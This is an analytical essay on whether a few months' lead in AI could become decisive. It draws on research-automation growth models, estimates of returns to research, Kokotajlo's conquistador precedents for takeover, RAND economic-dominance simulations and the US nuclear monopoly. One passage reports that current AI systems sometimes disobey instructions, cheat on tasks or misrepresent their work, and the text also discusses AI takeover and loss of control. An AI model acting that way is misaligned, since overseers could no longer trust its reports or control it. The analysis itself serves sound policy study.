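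Progress may already be speeding up. Epoch AI found that its score for the best models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. But Epoch AI also found that, from January 2026 onwards, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and only four months. Different ways of calculating the lag may explain some of the mismatch. If faster progress explains it, open-weight models are fewer months behind than the older trend would suggest, but the gap in ability is still 8 points.

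Several of the leaks could also stop when they matter most. A follower can distil a model only if it can query it, so a laboratory that used its best model only for its own research would give outsiders no answers to copy. It would probably also publish less, and if AI did most of the research, it would have fewer employees for a rival to hire. Even while outsiders still have access, companies are learning to detect distillation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of models built this way may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios.

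That would leave theft as the follower's main hope. A thief would need enough chips to run the stolen model, and more to keep improving it at the leader's pace. But faster progress also makes theft more valuable, because a copy of the leader's newest weights could then be worth several years of research at today's pace.

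## Whether AI-driven research would widen a lead quickly

While people do AI research, a laboratory can speed it up only by hiring or by buying more chips. Once AI does the research, every improvement in AI also makes the researchers better, and a lead of a few months could turn into a large lead in capability. Economists have a standard model for working out when this would happen. It replaces Bostrom's recalcitrance, which has no units, with quantities that researchers can try to estimate.

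### A model of research done by AI

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer's programs get out of a fixed stock of chips. Software improves when researchers find better algorithms, training methods or data. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the rate of improvement is

dS/dt = a × L^λ × S^φ

where L is research labour and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so twice as many make less than twice the progress. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed staff improves software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find and the yearly percentage shrinks.

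With human researchers, L grows only as fast as laboratories hire. Now suppose AI can do all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as good lets those chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to S. The equation becomes

dS/dt = b × S^(λ + φ)

and percentage growth speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as saying that

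r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, r is 1.2. Because ideas are getting harder to find, a developer then needs about 1.8 times as much labour to double software again in the same time. But the last doubling of software doubled the labour available, so the next one takes about 7% less time. If φ is 0.25 instead, r is 0.8. The developer then needs about 2.4 times as much labour but still has only twice as much, so the next doubling takes 11% longer.

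Acceleration this mild is hard to notice at first. With r at 1.2 in this example, software has to become a thousand times better before the pace doubles. But each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, and the total time for all the doublings is finite. If the first takes a month, software becomes infinitely good under the formula after about 15 months.

### What acceleration does to a three-month lag

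On the simplest curve of this kind, capability equals 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Suppose two developers follow this curve, one three months behind the other.

| Months until the leader reaches T | Months until the follower does | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
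| 1 | 4 | 4 |

The lag is three months in every row. The ratio between the two developers would stay the same if both grew at a constant percentage rate, but here it rises from 1.25 to 1.5 in six months and from 1.5 to 4 in the next five. A government that judged the danger by the size of the gap would therefore get its clearest warning late.

The table assumes that nothing leaks from the leader to the follower and that growth stays on the curve, but nobody expects a real system to reach T. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives several reasons why growth must leave the curve before then. Algorithms may approach the best possible use of a chip, the available training data may lack information on many subjects, and each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, adds that the formula could still fit well over a huge range of capability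 before it fails.

Once the leader's progress levels off, the follower starts to catch up. If both have the same ceiling, the follower reaches it three months later and the ratio returns to 1, unless the leader has used the interval to stop the follower. Acceleration therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage. Its maximum size depends on how fast and how far the leader advances before progress slows.

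### Estimates of r and of the jump

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r probably exceeds 1. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and found that software had probably improved faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their range for r alongside other estimates, including those of Erdil and colleagues and of Ho and Whitfill.

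| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI and computer science | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
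| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of ability | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include it. The derivation of one of these figures shows how uncertain they are. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from data on computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They doubled this to 2.8 because developers can use a more efficient training method to make AI smarter as well as cheaper. They raised it to 4 to allow for improvements after the main training run. Then they cut it to 1.2, partly because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep running more experiments each year, and partly because returns should worsen as software nears its limits. Each of these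 judgements is reasonable, but several of them change the estimate by much more than the 0.2 that separates it from 1.

Davidson and Houlden also simulated how big the jump would be. Their simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this 900-fold increase in labour to make software progress only about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, because the copies would duplicate work and have to share the same chips for their experiments. After that, progress speeds up or slows down depending on r, which falls as software approaches a ceiling. They put the ceiling between a million and ten quadrillion times the starting efficiency.

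They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. The chances of the same progress in under four months are about 40% and 10%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in the exact numbers.

Davidson and Houlden say that effective compute, which counts both more chips and better software, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seven-month lead has about four times as much effective compute as its rival. If progress is three times as fast, the same lead means 56 times as much, and if it is ten times as fast, nearly 700,000 times as much. Useful ability grows much more slowly than effective compute. Davidson and Houlden suggest that a millionfold increase in effective compute might take a company from 30,000 AIs as good as top experts,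 thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast.

The first jump in speed does not depend on r. Even if r is below 1, progress speeds up sharply when AI takes over the research, and slows down only afterwards. A lead could therefore widen a great deal without self-sustaining acceleration.

Tadepalli objects to a different assumption in the standard model, that enough copies of a weak AI equal a strong one. That would mean enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Both have to improve quickly, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of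 research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes successfully half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while returns on efficiency are 1.07. Both exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. If that is right, AI's success at a new research task is a poor guide to whether an explosion is near. The cost of tasks AI can already do would be a better guide, but published estimates of how fast it is falling differ by a factor of ten.

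### The time each round takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, like a bank balance that earns interest every instant. Ord objects that AI improves in rounds. A developer has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round of AI improvement takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number fit before any given date, so capability can't reach infinity by then, however much each round adds. It could do so only if the rounds got shorter quickly enough. For example, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years if they lasted one year, six months, three months and so on. Ord thinks the length of a round is very unlikely to approach zero, because some steps will always take a while. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,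 2026) notes that a training run can now take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it.

Ord finds it more plausible that growth would go through phases. It would start at the steady pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a steady but much faster pace when the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off.

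His account also suggests measuring a lead in rounds. A three-month lead is one round if each round takes three months, and 13 rounds if each takes a week. If each round makes AI 20% more capable, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as the follower in the first case and about 11 times as capable in the second. The ratio stops rising when rounds stop getting shorter, and it falls as the leader's progress levels off. Ord himself warns that this kind of self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

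In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that an intelligence explosion was credible but would probably not happen. This is not very reassuring because, as his paper points out, even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Thorstad's objections and a reply

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that proponents of an intelligence explosion assume sustained rapid growth without giving good evidence for it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad thinks many of Bostrom's examples only describe what fast improvement would look like. He thinks others restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that AI might be a single insight away from an explosion.

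This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's book, which offered a formula without measurements. It applies less to the later estimates of r, which are at least the right kind of evidence. Thorstad is also right that good ideas become harder to find, but the example with r at 1.2 shows that progress can still accelerate if the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty. His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because one essential input that does not grow can limit progress even if all the others grow.

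Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also cite evidence that machine learning could meet the demanding growth assumptions the strong version needs.

A government that is seven months behind could be alarmed without believing in unlimited growth. Even a burst that packed three years of progress into one and then faded would temporarily leave it 21 months behind at today's pace. But critics who accept that such a burst is possible can still doubt that it would be decisive, since many of the arguments about nuclear deterrence allow for a rival that is a few years ahead.

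Thorstad also objects that the philosopher David Chalmers, another defender of the idea of an intelligence explosion, confuses the ability to design AI with intelligence in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gap between the two could arise. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, where a computer can easily check the result, and much more slowly at work that depends on experience of the outside world. The leader's research would then advance quickly while its manufacturing and military command improved little. Its hacking ability could still improve quickly, since a program can often test whether an attack has worked.

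### Whether experiments would run short of chips

Of the possible bottlenecks, researchers disagree most about computing power for experiments. An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new training idea works. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for computing time.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce chips, for instance by improving the choice of experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still λ + φ > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research output however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ above 1, which means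 that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour and chips replace each other easily. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full size needed more chips every year. When they allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

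Their data cannot show which version is right. They have only 27 observations and had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the real proportion changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Even allowing for different definitions, the gap between these figures shows that outsiders know little about how laboratories use their chips.

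Much therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have let researchers run experiments with less compute in the past. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this does not help, because the same algorithms also let developers train more advanced models, and experiments have to scale with those models. Testing ideas at a thousandth of full size does not help either, if that remains the smallest useful fraction. AI would have to learn to draw conclusions from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but call the overall evidence mixed.

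Researchers' guesses fall between the extremes. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which researchers expected a tenfold cut in computing power to slow their progress by only 40%. This suggests that computing power limits progress, but much less than a σ near zero implies. However, the researchers were guessing about conditions they had never worked in.

A shortage of chips would slow the leader, but it might not narrow the gap between the United States and China, because the American lead in computing power would matter more. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that rate, the American laboratory would make as much progress in a year as the Chinese one makes in 23 months, adding about 11 months to its lead, not counting any gains from copying. Two American laboratories with similar numbers of chips would stay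 level with each other.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues used recent data to test whether the feedback from AI to AI research could already sustain itself. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which raises the best models' score on Epoch AI's capability index by about seven points. To sustain the feedback, those seven points must also triple the research effort, so research productivity must rise by roughly 15% per point. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents, but that it has been increasing.

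On these figures, a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026. That conclusion is fragile, because the same analysis also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the estimated gain already exceeds. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so total research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

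Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic calculated these shares by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

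The figure is less direct evidence of speed than it seems. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, so most of the speedup comes as AI's share approaches 100%. The figure's rapid rise is more striking than its level. We can learn almost nothing from it about the gap between rivals, because no Chinese laboratory has published a comparable figure, and OpenAI and Google also report using AI in most of their technical work.

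Other evidence on speed comes from people who work with AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by the evaluation group METR, in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a 2026 Anthropic report that put the gain at about fourfold. They also cite a finding that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They consider the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret. People can misjudge their own productivity, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many discoveries, especially if experiments have to wait for chips.

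How much a speed-up widens a lead depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose the leading laboratory's progress became seven times as fast, and a rival was six months behind. If the rival were still improving at the old rate, it would need about three and a half years to match six months of the leader's progress. If the rival had sped up equally, it would still be six months behind, but the gap in capability would be larger because six months would now bring more progress.

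Current AI systems also have weaknesses that slow research. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. People therefore have to check the answers and take over the hardest problems, which limits the pace of research however fast the AI works.

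AI systems that do well on benchmarks do not always speed up real work. Two developers whose systems score about the same on public benchmarks may therefore differ in how much those systems speed up further AI research, which makes the gap between the developers harder to judge.

All of these measurements treat each laboratory separately, although laboratories also learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers at once and finds that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field, even when no developer's progress would be self-amplifying alone. If this is true of the real field, a laboratory can't accelerate away from its rivals by keeping its discoveries secret, because it still needs theirs. But a laboratory whose own feedback is strong enough can pull ahead without sharing.

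## Whether a short lead could still change the world order

The leader in AI may stay ahead for only a few months, and its advantage may shrink once its progress levels off. It could still change the world order in that time by doing something nobody can undo, such as destroying a rival's nuclear forces. It could also use the income from its head start to extend its lead, or set up treaties and institutions that last after others catch up. Other states could also fear such a lead enough to change course before anyone has it.

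A safeguard against one of these dangers may be useless against another. For instance, well-hidden missiles would discourage a surprise attack but would not stop a rival from growing richer every year until nobody could compete with it.

### An act that nobody can undo

If takeoff lasted only days, only the leader would have superintelligence, at least briefly. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a slow takeoff could also produce a decisive advantage. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world might well have been able to conquer it. If AI makes technology advance a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months would amount to 30 years of progress, by the same arithmetic that Aschenbrenner later used. The ordinary lags between developers could then be enough, even if no laboratory made a sudden breakthrough.

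Kokotajlo also thought the lead could lengthen, because the leading project can use everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own. Critics replied that a project that hides its inventions gives up the income from selling them, and that in an economy that AI makes grow very quickly, competitors that sell theirs would soon outspend it. Kokotajlo answered that developers can charge people for using a system without revealing how it works, and that a government could tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project. He agreed that a decisive advantage was more likely with a government involved.

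A single project 30 years ahead is also much weaker than a whole country 30 years ahead. Engineers sent back from 1975 to 1945 would know how a microprocessor works, but they would first have to build the industry needed to make one.

An irreversible act has to work the first time, and its effects have to last after the rival catches up. A disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would probably fail the first test. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, even a perfect intelligence will sometimes lose, because enemies in war quickly learn to be unpredictable. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins by matching the other. Even the best strategist will win only half the time against someone who chooses by tossing a coin. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could foresee everything,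 but unpredictability does not help a defender whose codes the attacker has already broken.

The leader might try something smaller, such as repeatedly sabotaging its rival's data centres. This could make a temporary lead permanent, if the attacks did not start a war first.

### Small forces and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo disputes the assumption that one group could take over the world only if it were more powerful than everyone else combined. He cites three commanders who started with far less power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave tiny Portugal control of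 much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to a mixture of technology and strategies such as kidnapping the emperor. He is unsure which technologies mattered. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guessed that steel armour had helped Cortés most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave this ranking only a 20% chance of being right.

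One objection is that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before Cortés besieged it. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo correctly replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso captured ports from the sea and did not conquer the empires behind them.

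About 98% of the army that Cortés led against the Aztecs were native allies, many of whom had their own reasons to hate Aztec rule. Kokotajlo sees this as part of how a small group wins, since it can exploit existing quarrels. But the result then depends on those quarrels, so an AI leader that copied Cortés would need other countries, or people inside the rival state, willing to fight on its side.

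Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the invaders won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. We would need to count the failures to know how often a small advantage is enough, and Kokotajlo does not claim to have done so. He says that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. After reading more history, he reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

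The conquests suggest that a small advantage can be enough, but they are weaker evidence that a short-lived one can be. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an afternoon in 1532, but the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572, and Spain kept its advantage in ships, steel and immunity throughout. If the Incas had been six months behind and catching up, the emperor's capture might have made little difference. They also had no idea what Pizarro was about to do, whereas American and Chinese officials already write about what the other side might do with a lead in AI.

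### A head start that compounds

Spain could take its time because its advantage lasted. An AI leader could make its advantage last by reinvesting what it earns. Sytsma (2026) examines when this would happen in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer catch up.

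The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks up to four gaps between them:

- Quality is how productive each side's AI is.
- Deployment is how widely each economy uses AI.
- Hardware is the stock of chips and data centres that runs it.
- Capital is everything else, such as machines and buildings. The model tracks this gap separately only when investment responds slowly to new opportunities.

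Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the two sides are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. In simplified notation, the equation for quality is

yearly change in quality gap = a + (f × quality gap) + (b × deployment gap)

The term a is an outside advantage that lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The number b measures how much developers learn from seeing people use their AI. The number f measures whether an existing gap between two rivals tends to grow or shrink. If f is −0.14, the follower's copying halves the gap every five years. If f is positive, the leader uses its better AI to pull further ahead. The r in the earlier models instead measures whether a single developer's research speeds up.

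The highest value of f that Sytsma allows is 0.5, at which the gap doubles every 17 months. The gap is a logarithm, so doubling it squares the ratio. If the leader's AI started out 1.5 times as good as a rival's, it would be 2.25 times as good after 17 months and about 5 times as good after 33, even without help from the other terms.

A lead can also grow when f is negative. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI attracts wider use. Suppose the gaps in quality and deployment would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year without these two effects. Both gaps will still grow if the strengths of the effects, multiplied together, exceed 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. A shortage of chips can stop this flywheel, but another loop may then keep the lead growing. The richer side buys more hardware, which lets it use more AI, which makes it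 richer still. In that case the shortage protects the leader, because the follower cannot afford enough chips to catch up.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Since f has never been measured, Sytsma had to work out a plausible maximum. Software for AI has improved fast enough to double effective compute about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Eth and Davidson suggested that automated research would make this 3 to 6 times as fast, and Sytsma takes 4. The extra speed is then (4 − 1) × 1.4, or 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this improves the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of that half survives as a gap after rivals have copied what they can:

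0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. Studies of how much AI progress comes from better algorithms give some support for the half, but the quarter is a guess about how much leaks, which is one of the main points of disagreement about short leads. The ceiling would be about 1.05 if half of the gain survived copying, and about 0.1 if a twentieth did.

The calculation also does not quite match how Sytsma uses it. It adds a constant 0.53 a year to the gap, whereas f multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The gap grows more slowly in the model than the calculation implies below that ratio, and faster above it.

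### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for each combination of the four lead lengths with fast or slow investment. Extreme dominance means the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster per year.

| Length of the initial lead | Extreme dominance, fast investment | Extreme dominance, slow investment |
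|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Making the initial lead eight times as long raises the share by less than 20 percentage points. In the middle of the range Sytsma considers, a three-month lead from outside advantage makes the leader's AI only about 13% better before any feedback begins.

Leads this small can grow so large because the model is built so that any gap keeps growing once feedback outweighs copying. The length of the initial lead mainly affects how soon the gap reaches a hundredfold. Sytsma notes that if the follower tried harder to catch up as it fell further behind, the gap would eventually level off, though perhaps at an enormous size. The follower in the model also never makes a lucky discovery of its own.

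Besides the runs that end in extreme dominance, 28% have a growing gap, but after 20 years the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer than the follower. In the remaining 21%, the follower catches up.

Extreme dominance nearly always comes from a self-reinforcing gap in quality, which occurs when f is positive. This is the case in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reach extreme dominance. Reinvestment in hardware drives 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drives two. In an article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the typical run with a positive f takes about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, although some take only three. The slower routes typically take about 14.5 years.

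These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for f. Sytsma drew f at random from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so the gap is self-reinforcing in about 62.5% of the runs. About 78% of those runs end in extreme dominance, compared with about 5% of the rest. If the chance of a positive f were only one in five and everything else stayed the same, the overall share would be about 20% instead of 51%. Sytsma claims that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", but whether a positive f is exceptional is in dispute.

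The simulations are useful mainly for showing what would have to be true for a short lead to change the world order. If a gap in AI quality tends to widen itself, a head start of a few months could matter enormously. If it does not, the leader usually needs exceptionally strong links between income, hardware and learning. Sytsma points out that China is good at building infrastructure and using technology on a large scale, so it might gain an advantage by this slower route without having the best models.

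### When the follower acts

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and limits its supply of chips and infrastructure. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries, so the leader earns and learns less. The table shows how often each policy prevented extreme dominance within the 20 years, as a share of the runs that were heading for it.

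| Policy | If the quality gap feeds on itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Where the policies fail to prevent a hundredfold gap, they still delay it. Strong denial delays it by an average of 1.3 years if the quality gap is self-reinforcing and by 6.9 years if it is not.

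Sytsma concludes from these and earlier starting points that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs in which the quality gap is self-reinforcing, where strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower starts early but only 12% if it waits for a fivefold gap. In the other runs, force matters a good deal. Strong denial works about three times as often as weak denial, and its success rate hardly changes over a range of early starting points. There are only about 80 of these runs, so the exact percentages mean little.

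It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut the leader off from chips. The United States could try if China were ahead, because it and its allies control much of the supply. If the United States were ahead, China's main means of doing so would be its threat to Taiwan.

A country could have a hundred times its rival's income and still not dominate it. Sytsma models income and leaves out armies, alliances and the danger that AI escapes control. North Korea, which Fearon uses as an example of a secure nuclear power, already has less than a hundredth of America's income. But if a leader with a hundred times the follower's income spent a tenth of it on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire yearly output. The follower might be safe from invasion but have little say in how the rest of the world is run.

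### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and many people thought this lead would let it rule the world.

| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The United States destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | Washington proposes international control, and Moscow refuses |
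| 1947 | 13 | The United States promises aid to countries resisting communism |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | Western countries found NATO, and the Soviet Union tests a bomb |

Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the American monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. President Truman rejected preventive war.

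He had practical reasons as well as moral ones. In 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and 39 people needed two days to assemble each bomb. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated the effect of dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. They did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

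Stalin was willing to challenge the United States despite its nuclear monopoly. He blockaded West Berlin when the United States had about 50 bombs and he had none, and Truman responded by flying in food and coal. Communists also took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and in China in 1949. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from going further, but we cannot tell whether he would have done so without it.

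American leaders also misjudged how long they had. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably get a bomb in mid-1953. A government that overestimates its lead may wait until it is too late to attack or to offer a deal.

The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon does not automatically bring domination, but it is weaker evidence about software. The United States needed four years to build 170 bombs, while a company that finishes training a model can run thousands of copies almost at once. An AI leader might therefore do far more in its first few months, at least in hacking and research.

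### An offer from the only nuclear power

The United States tried to turn its temporary lead into a permanent arrangement. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and advised by a panel under David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could use atomic energy only in safe ways. Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and put the revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

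The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. Under the American plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work and admit inspectors while only the United States had bombs. The Soviet Union feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly and declined to support it in December 1946.

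Talks continued for almost three more years. On 16 September 1949, 18 days after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the Security Council voted to send the record of the discussions to the General Assembly.

This bears on Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win first and make a generous offer afterwards. Baruch's offer was generous in some ways, since it would eventually have ended the American monopoly. But the Soviet Union could expect to have its own bomb within a few years, so it had little reason to accept an inferior position until then. Aschenbrenner could reply that a rival facing superintelligence could not expect to catch up. If so, the offer would work only if the lead was large and the rival knew it, because a rival that was only slightly behind would have reason to wait.

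### What outlasts a lead

The world order that the United States helped to build outlasted its nuclear monopoly, but the bomb explains little of it. Governments agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1944 and signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, before the first atomic test. NATO and American aid to Western Europe came during the monopoly, but the United States was also making about half of the world's manufactured goods at the time.

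Japan is a better example of a winner dictating terms. Truman refused Stalin's request to occupy part of the country's northern island, and American officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946. Japan has never amended it. But the Americans could dictate these terms because they had defeated and occupied Japan, which they never could do to the Soviet Union despite their atomic monopoly.

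A head start can also last because it is written into a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a bomb before 1967. China qualifies because it first tested one in 1964, while India, which first tested one in 1974, still does not. The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers, but neither imposed this division alone. Most other states accepted it in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks.

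AI might offer more ways to make a temporary lead last. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI* in 2026. In it, Jacob Stokes of CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and the political effects that follow from these changes.

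These differ in how long their effects would last. Faster growth matters most if it compounds. A new weapon gives the leader an advantage until the rival gets the weapon too or finds a defence, unless the leader uses it first. Loss of control could be irreversible even though nobody chose it. The political effects could also hurt the leader, for example if AI put so many of its people out of work that the country became ungovernable.

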